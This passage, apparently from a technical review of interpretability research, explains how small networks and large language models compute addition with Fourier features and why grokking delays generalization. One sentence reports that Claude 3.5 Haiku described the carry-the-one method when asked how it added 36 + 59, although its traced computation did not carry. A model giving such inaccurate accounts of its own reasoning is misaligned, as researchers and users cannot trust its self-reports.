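2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and likewise into sin(w(a + b)).
3. The output matrix turns these into a score for each c, cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, but the two answers next to the right one on the circle of 113 points score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

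Much of the evidence came from Fourier transforms, which split a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Five cosines of the form in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

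Nanda and colleagues also deleted parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten patterns from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures, numbers that track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is the loss when only those five are removed. At earlier checkpoints, restricted loss was already falling and excluded loss on the training pairs was already rising while the ordinary test loss stayed flat, so the mechanism had been growing before it affected the answers. Barez and colleagues call this the setting where researchers have demonstrated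 progress measures most completely. However, calculating these measures requires the final frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues could not use the measures to predict when the network would generalize.

### Weights on paper

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a simpler network. It has two layers, no biases and no attention, and each hidden neuron squares its input. A neuron with frequency w has these weights:

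- cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number;
- cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number;
- cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) for the answer c.

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random angles that shift the waves. Call the three angles in the list A, B and C. The neuron adds its two inputs and squares the sum:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The output weight multiplies this by cos C. A product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference plus half the cosine of the sum, so cos(A + B) cos C contains the term

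½cos(A + B − C) = ½cos(w(a + b − c))

The phases cancel in the wanted term, but each of the other eight terms in the complete product keeps some combination of random phases. Those eight terms largely cancel when summed over many neurons, while the wanted term adds up.

It remains to sum over the frequencies. Let r = a + b − c. Then

Σ cos(2πkr/p), for k from 0 to p − 1, equals p if r is a multiple of p, and 0 otherwise

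If c is the right answer, all p cosines equal 1, so they sum to p. If c is wrong, the angles 2πkr/p are evenly spaced around the circle, and their cosines sum to 0. For example, if p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, then a + b = 7, so the right answer is 7 mod 5 = 2.

| Answer c | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
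| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0 |

A network can leave out k = 0 because it adds the same amount to every answer. It also needs only one of k and p − k, because their columns are identical. That leaves (p − 1)/2 frequencies, two in this example and 56 for p = 113.

The solution is approximate at any finite width. With N neurons spread evenly over the frequencies, the right answer gets a signal of N/2, and the leftover terms add noise with a standard deviation of about √N. The signal is 50 and the noise about 10 with 100 neurons, compared with 1,250 and about 50 with 2,500 neurons.

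Gromov trained networks of this kind for p = 97 and compared them with the formula. Their weights were periodic, with approximately random phases, and the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases. The match was closer with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, than with plain gradient descent. At a given width, trained networks could do better than the formula because training adjusted the phases to improve the cancellation. The formula gives the form of the trained weights but not their phases. The same weights work with ReLU, although the network needs more neurons.

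*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the formula to multiplication. For a prime p, every nonzero remainder is a power of a suitable number g, so multiplying two remainders means adding their exponents. Networks trained on multiplication do have periodic weights when the numbers are ordered by exponent. Other tasks are harder to learn; according to Gromov, networks trained on more than 90% of the table for a³ + ab² + b still failed on the rest.

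### Why training should choose these weights

Many other weights would give the right answers. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed some that solve the task without isolated frequencies. They use the margin to explain why training favors single frequencies. The margin is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, on the input where this difference is smallest. An earlier theorem showed that, for a class of networks that includes this one, the weights with the lowest loss approach the largest margin possible for their size as weight decay becomes very weak.

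Their proof starts with a single neuron. Averaged over the addition table, the amount by which it raises the right answer above the average wrong one is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), over all nonzero frequencies j

where û, v̂ and ŵ measure how much of each frequency is in the neuron's weights for a, b and c. The total of their squares is fixed. If a neuron divides its budget equally among m frequencies, each of the three factors shrinks by √m. Each product then shrinks by m√m, and the sum of the m products by √m. Using two frequencies instead of one thus costs about 29% of the benefit, so every neuron does best with a single frequency.

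A network made of such neurons must also keep the highest score among wrong answers low. When all nonzero frequencies have equal strength, every wrong answer scores −1 and the right one scores p − 1. If a frequency is missing, some wrong answers score higher than others, as the columns of the table for p = 5 show. This is why, by the theorem, a network with the maximum margin uses every frequency.

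Morwani and colleagues proved this for an unusual form of weight decay, which penalizes the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector. As predicted, networks trained that way had almost all of each neuron's power in one frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically had about 90% of a neuron's power.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied does not fit the second half of the theorem, since it used five of the 56 frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that one-hidden-layer networks with one-hot inputs learn all the frequencies, but adding either a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. They say they do not know why.

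A maximum-margin argument describes the end of training, and He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, describe how a network gets there. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. Write α for the strength of one of them in the input weights and β for its strength in the output weights, with phases φ and ψ. In this network, both numbers pass through the same input weights, so the correct output phase is 2φ. While all the weights are small, the frequencies hardly affect one another, and gradient flow increases

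α²β cos(2φ − ψ)

for each one separately. The phases turn towards ψ = 2φ, and the strengths grow faster the better the phases are aligned.

Once the phases are aligned and the two layers are in balance, the strength x of a frequency follows dx/dt = x², in suitable units. The solution x₀/(1 − x₀t) becomes infinite at t = 1/x₀. If one frequency starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010, the first becomes infinite at about t = 91, when the second has grown only to 0.11. In practice the stronger frequency stops growing once the network starts to fit the data, but by then it dominates the neuron. In the two-layer linear network, early growth is exponential, so a 10% lead between equally strong targets would stay at 10%. He et al. call the competition a lottery because the random starting strengths and phases decide which frequency wins.

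When the two inputs share weights, so that φ₁ = φ₂, two of the unwanted terms in Gromov's expansion lose their random phases and no longer cancel. The network then also gives the wrong answers 2a and 2b scores about half as high as the right answer's. For a = 3, b = 8 and p = 23, the highest peak is at 11, with smaller peaks at 6 and 16. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights increase the network's confidence in it.

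The three results rest on different assumptions.

| Result | Width | Activation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit weights | Error shrinks as width grows | Square; ReLU needs more neurons | None needed for the formula |
| Maximum margin | At least 4(p − 1) neurons | Square | Complete addition table |
| Training path | Many neurons, so that unwanted terms cancel | Mainly square, with small starting weights | Complete addition table |

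The square activation is a less restrictive assumption than it seems. He et al. trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the activation. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, the level of chance, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when summed over neurons with evenly spread phases. The remaining |x|/2 terms are symmetric around zero, like the square.

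Training on the complete table is a more serious restriction. It leaves no unseen pairs, so neither theorem directly explains why a network trained on 30% of the table gets the rest right. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) covers a wider family of tasks but has the same restriction.

No one has a formula for the whole training run either. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) derives the complete loss curve of a large model that learns an identity matrix. It has no such solution for the version of the problem with three indices instead of two, which is closely related to modular addition.

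### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two transformers on addition modulo 59 that differed only in their attention. One had ordinary attention, as in the study by Nanda and colleagues, and the other gave all positions equal weight. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the networks used different algorithms.

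They named the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the clock, because it adds two angles as one adds hours. It needs to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, which ordinary attention can do. With equal attention, a network can only average the two points before the MLP layer. The average lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into pairs of opposite slices, one pair for each answer. The network only has to find the right slices, which takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication. This is the pizza algorithm, and its scores are

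|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because a single circle can't distinguish between pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the answers differ. A network can compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. The equal-attention network got 33% of the pairs right with one circle and 91% with three.

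The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. In the equal-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, but in the other network it mostly did not. After Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores. The clock formula explained 75%, which someone with only that formula might have taken as rough confirmation.

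### How networks multiply permutations

A similar disagreement arose over group multiplication, which extends modular addition to other groups of operations, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and has to output the one that results from doing both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve the task with representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations. The score for c is then the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of

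ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c. If c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case. Different networks used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence that networks share a family of solutions, but also that studying a single network is not enough to understand the others.

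Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons responded to cosets, which here are sets of all the reorderings that share a simple property, such as putting object 5 first. In a neuron that tests for this property, the contributions of the two inputs cancel to zero exactly when the combined reordering has it. Other neurons test other positions, and together the neurons identify the answer.

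Chughtai and colleagues had four main kinds of evidence:

- The scores correlated with the traces of particular representations.
- The embeddings and output weights appeared to store the matrices.
- The neurons appeared to multiply the matrices.
- The network's performance depended on the parts they had identified.

Stander and colleagues accepted the correlation and the dependence but proved that counting shared cosets would produce the same correlation. They could not find the stored matrices or the multiplication, except in the simple case of tracking whether a reordering is even or odd.

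They also looked for results on which the two theories differ. The output weights of neurons that tested the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. For neurons that tested related but different cosets, and often shared a representation, the correlation was about zero. They then reversed the sign of one input's embedding, which should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they reversed both signs, which should preserve the cancellation, accuracy stayed at 100%.

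One of their tests now looks less specific to cosets. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they took as evidence for cosets because an absolute value detects zero better than ReLU does. But He and colleagues later found that networks trained on modular addition also keep perfect accuracy after that change. The margin theorem does not settle the dispute either. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for reorderings of up to five objects, each neuron's weights belong to a single representation, but coset neurons can also satisfy that condition.

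In this dispute, both groups could see every weight and test every input. Most of what Chughtai and colleagues observed was real, but it was consistent with two different computations that use the same directions. An ablation has the same limitation, because it shows that the network needs a direction but not what the network computes with it. Stander and colleagues conclude that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until researchers have tested it with interventions. Language models are harder to study, because researchers can test only a small sample of the possible inputs and have no exact mathematical description of the task.

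### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues tried to unify these solutions by comparing them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime p can't be factored the way 91 can be factored into 7 and 13, so a network uses approximate remainders. Each neuron activates for a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and sets from several circles overlap only at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset, which connects modular addition to the findings on permutations.

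This account predicts that a network that picks its frequencies at random needs only about log p of them to separate the right answer from the rest. By the formula, when the modulus p is 59, four frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer falls short by a tenth of the maximum score. Eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times as large. In trained networks with embeddings, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with p, as predicted.

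Most of the first-layer neurons that they examined added a wave in a to a wave in b before applying ReLU, whether the network was supposed to be a clock or a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, worked out the consequence. If both waves have the same phase φ, the neuron's input is

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb)

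which depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. That is the pizza's first step. They trained 703 networks of each architecture and found that the phases were nearly always close to equal in both kinds of transformer. In the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance within a frequency group, for the supposed clock as well as for the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally in practice.

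If that is right, the original account is still correct about the circles, the frequencies and the cosine scores, but ordinary attention does not multiply the coordinates, and the ReLU after it does most of the multiplication. The outputs of the two published transformers still depend on a − b to different degrees, so whether they run the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. For groups between the extremes of modular addition and permutations, McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that networks learn approximate cosets.

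## How large language models add

Researchers have found Fourier features in several language models, even though these models learn much besides addition from text and ordinary sums don't wrap around at a prime number. These features represent a number by sines and cosines of specific periods. Researchers disagree about how the models use them.

### Waves in base ten

Zhou, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260 in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). It answered 99.7% of unseen problems correctly. They then calculated how much each layer added to the score of every possible answer. Many of these contributions formed waves across the possible answers, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP layers also added slower waves, which favoured all numbers of roughly the right size.

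Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needed these waves by removing either the fast ones, with periods of about ten or less, or the slow ones. Accuracy fell as follows.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers put answers off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from attention caused errors smaller than six. The fast waves therefore determine the last digit, and the slow waves determine the answer's approximate size.

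The modular network had a prime modulus, so any single frequency could distinguish all the answers. Base ten offers fewer frequencies, because anything that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers and must be a sum of waves that fit a whole number of times into ten. Their periods are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and GPT-2-XL used four of the five. Some of these waves carry only part of the information. Period 2 distinguishes only odd from even numbers, and period 5 does not distinguish 3 from 8, but together they determine the last digit, because 2 × 5 = 10. This is the exact form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which McCracken and colleagues could apply only approximately to a prime.

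Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar periods without any fine-tuning in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activations for each number a from 0 to 99 with nine functions:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This shape is called a generalized helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses it, the model's activation for the first number in a sum was replaced with the helix fit's activation for a different number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual activation for that number and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial fit.

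To see what such waves can and cannot do, suppose a model computes 36 + 59 by scoring each candidate answer c with the sum of cos(2π(c − 95)/T) over the four periods T, weighted equally.

| Candidate answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
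| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The neighbours of 95 score far below it, but answers ten away score almost as high, and 195 scores the same. The model therefore needs another signal of the answer's size, such as the linear part of the helix. The modular network had a much wider margin, and its best wrong answer scored about 2.6 out of 5.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether failed carries explained the errors, but answers that were ten too low were no more likely than other errors to come from sums that needed a carry. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were all multiples of ten. This is weaker evidence, because they could not examine the activations of these closed models, and a person who forgets to carry makes the same kind of mistake.

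The straight line alone would not be precise enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J got more than 80% right.

### Following 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, using the sparse features of a transcoder in place of the MLP neurons. To find out what each feature did, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph splits into two main paths:

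1. Early features register the approximate size and the last digit of each number.
2. On the size path, features for a number near 36 plus a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
3. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activate features for sums ending in 5.
4. The two paths together favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The size estimate can be wrong by almost five in either direction without changing the result. No step carries the one explicitly, because the size path already separates 95 from 85. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

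When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the output changed to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph captures the separation between the paths better than the exact arithmetic within them.

The features for pairs of last digits act as a lookup table. They provide the intermediate layer that a general "sum is 5" feature needs. A single unit that adds its inputs and then applies a threshold cannot respond to all digit pairs that sum to 5 and no others. Its total input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 combined is the same as for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 combined, because both contain the same four digits. If the first two pairs exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, although neither sums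 to 5.

The size path corresponds roughly to the slow waves and the last-digit path to the fast ones. Other features in Haiku, such as those for numbers that start with 9 or 95, do not fit the Fourier description. Numbers that start with 9, for example, come in blocks of growing length (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999), so no fixed period describes them.

### A trigonometric identity or a lookup table

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models use the clock algorithm, in which a network adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent both numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. They could not isolate the algorithm's central step, the trigonometric identity that multiplies the coordinates of the two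 numbers, so they showed that a helix for the sum appears and affects the answer, but not how the MLP layers produce it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum had less effect, and they suspected that the model also uses other methods.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models have no single method of addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the 8-billion version, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. For each operation, the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Each neuron slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted its rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the problems it covered by 29 percentage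 points on average, from about 95%. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and regard Fourier features as only part of it. They chose the categories themselves and note that other groupings are possible.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to a range of results helps estimate the result's size. The accounts differ on whether these neurons act as independent rules or as parts of one calculation.

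In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for a single calculation in at least part of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, that were central to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons instead left accuracy at 86%. Each of the 28 neurons had a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the outputs of neurons with the same period added up to an arrow pointing at the angle for the correct sum. This closely resembles the modular network, in which each neuron specialized in a single frequency.

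Llama's MLP layers also multiply two different projections of their input, as the identity requires. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one number from each projection. But for ordinary sums, both projections mixed the two numbers in all 28 neurons, so the neurons' design allows the model to compute the identity but doesn't show that it does.

Researchers have to look at a model's intermediate steps to tell whether it finds the last digit of a sum with a lookup table or a clock, because a complete table and a perfect clock would give identical answers. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a table with 100 entries is enough to find it. Any such table can also be written exactly as a combination of waves with the five periods listed earlier.

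Researchers' findings depend partly on their tools. A transcoder favours features that are rarely active, and a feature for one pair of digits is active much less often than a wave-like feature. A transcoder could therefore make a rotation in Haiku look like a lookup table, much as sparse autoencoders break up smooth curves. Anthropic's researchers say that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation. None of these studies analysed the same model using both transcoder features and Fourier neurons.

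### Six months after August

Calendar questions are the closest thing in ordinary text to the modular addition task. The answers wrap around, and the months lie on a circle in the model's activations, so the model could answer by moving along that circle. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions when the step was no longer than one cycle.

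The researchers found that the model first computes an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the part of the activations that held the sum into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14 or 114, as predicted, in more than 60% of cases of this kind, and never named a month. It also gave different numbers for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Conversely, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February.

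The answers of 114 make sense if the model relies on waves with periods up to 100, since these waves cannot distinguish 14 from 114 or, as in the earlier table, 95 from 195. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for calendar questions and so does not represent it.

The month circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had combined the two numbers. Wrong answers often came from converting the sum to a month rather than from the addition. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", the researchers could still recover the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of their interventions.

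This result shows that the shape of a representation is not enough to identify the algorithm a model uses. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle, and adding months has the same symmetry, but the model adds on circles for base ten. It also could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. The study covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the later layers turn a sum of 14 into February.

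### Tokens and carries

Most of these experiments used numbers that fit into one token. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), how a model splits numbers into tokens determines whether Fourier features appear when it learns addition from scratch. If each token holds three digits, for example, the last token of 1,836 + 2,459 is 295, which is 836 + 459 modulo 1,000. The model then has to solve a modular problem for each token, and it develops circular representations. If the whole answer fits into one token, other methods also work, and the representation depends on the optimizer.

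This agrees with an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues. When they trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token sums, it developed no Fourier features and reached 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when they gave it fixed token embeddings from a model trained on text. Those embeddings thus already contained the periodic representation before the model learned the addition task.

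Longer sums also require carries, which modular addition does not have. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

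Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

If the model's estimate contains random noise, mistakes should occur mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. With a noise level of 0.05, for example, a true value of 0.97 would come out above 1 about 27% of the time, while 1.51 would almost never lead to a wrong carry. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern and usually put a digit off by one. Each column still involves addition modulo 10, but the toy model makes no prediction about the carry, to which Wen and colleagues trace most of the mistakes.

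Language models can add column by column without a separate token for each digit. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also cites Štefánik and colleagues, who found wave-like number representations across model families. They could predict a model's accuracy from how closely its representation of the answer matched the wave pattern.

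### How much of the modular solution carried over

These studies can be read as confirming the toy model, since language models represent numbers with waves and need those waves to do addition. On a more cautious reading, only the representation carried over, since base ten is enough to explain the periods and the periodic embeddings that helped GPT-2-small came from training on text. The single-period neurons in Llama 3.1 8B support a view between these two, because they show that part of the computation also has the predicted form. No one has shown the complete clock algorithm in a language model, and no formula gives the weights a language model uses to add.

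The periodic description is also less complete than in the toy model, where five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores. In GPT-J, the fitted helix reproduced about 86% of the effect of the full activation for one number. Replacing the real inputs to individual neurons with values from Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they measure different things. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose fit with the same number of dimensions, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

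Four idealizations of the toy model failed in language models:

- **A single task.** Haiku's feature for last digits 6 and 9 also helps predict the year of a journal citation. Volume 36 of *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.
- **One-hot inputs.** Unlike one-hot vectors, a language model's number embeddings already reflect size and last digit, and the tokenizer decides which numbers have an embedding of their own.
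- **Wrap-around at p.** Ordinary sums need an estimate of size as well as a remainder. Even when the answer does wrap around, as with months, Llama 3.1 8B computes the ordinary sum first.
- **A network free to spend all its capacity on addition.** The modular network can keep improving until it gets the whole addition table right. A language model gains little from perfect arithmetic because sums make up a small part of its training text. This may be why several partial methods coexist, though none of these studies varied the share of arithmetic in the text to find out.

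Nikankin and colleagues also followed these partial methods through the training of Pythia-6.9B. The neurons matching their rules accumulated gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps, and the researchers saw no sign that one mechanism had replaced another. The model was already good at arithmetic at their first checkpoint, so they could have missed an earlier abrupt change.

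## Grokking: why generalization comes late, and whether it does in pretraining

Power and colleagues named grokking in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* (2022), after training small transformers on tasks such as modular division. Test accuracy stayed close to chance long after the networks had fitted their training examples, then rose suddenly. Smaller training sets led to longer delays.

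The delay can be long. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. The network fitted the training pairs within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until it had trained for about ten times as long.

### A delay with no change of mechanism

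A delay of this kind needs very little. Suppose that training and test error both shrink with a time constant of 1,000 steps, and that the test error is always 100 times larger:

training error = e^(−t/1000) and test error = 100 e^(−t/1000)

The test error then crosses any given threshold about 4,605 steps (1,000 × ln 100) after the training error does. If an answer counts as correct when its squared error is below 0.04, and the errors follow a bell curve, accuracy reaches 95% when the mean squared error falls to 0.01.

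| Step | Training error | Training accuracy | Test error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% | 100 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 41% | 14 | 4% |
| 4,605 | 0.01 | 95% | 1 | 16% |
| 6,000 | 0.002 | over 99.9% | 0.25 | 31% |
| 8,000 | 0.0003 | over 99.9% | 0.034 | 73% |
| 9,210 | 0.0001 | over 99.9% | 0.01 | 95% |

The test error falls by the same proportion in every step, including the one where it crosses the threshold. Someone who saw only the accuracies, however, would see a network fit its training data and generalize much later.

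Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, derived this behaviour for a linear model. The model has a weight vector S and learns to imitate a teacher with a fixed weight vector T. Its inputs are d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, and it has n training examples. With D = S − T, gradient flow gives

dD/dt = −2ηΣD

where η is the learning rate and Σ is the matrix of correlations between inputs in the training set. Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue ν, D shrinks as e^(−2ηνt). If D starts out equally large in all these directions, the losses are averages over the eigenvalues:

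training loss = average of ν e^(−4ηνt) and test loss = average of e^(−4ηνt)

The extra ν arises because the training examples hardly vary along some directions, so errors in those directions add little to the training loss. New inputs vary equally in every direction, so the same errors add their full amount to the test loss.

When d and n are large, the smallest eigenvalue is (1 − √r)², where r = d/n. Late in training, this slowest direction dominates both losses, and the test loss is 1/(1 − √r)² times the training loss. For a very strict accuracy threshold, the delay is

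ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

With 810 inputs and 1,000 examples, r is 0.81 and the ratio between the losses is 100. A learning rate of 0.025 gives a time constant of 1,000 steps and, again, a delay of 4,605 steps. But in the actual model, the two losses start equal and separate gradually. Levi and colleagues required a squared error below 0.001 in their experiments, which is too loose a threshold for the simple formula to be accurate. Their more accurate expressions give a delay of about 2,200 steps in this example.

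This solution requires more examples than inputs. With fewer examples, the training data leave some directions unconstrained, and the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/r unless weight decay shrinks the weights in those directions. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs when there are fewer examples than inputs. Training quickly corrects the weights in the directions the data cover. In the other directions, only weight decay changes the random starting weights. With learning rate η and weight decay of strength λ, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, so the delay grows in proportion to 1/λ. For the default settings in their experiments (1,000 weights, 100 examples, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001), their bounds imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test loss takes at least 12,000.

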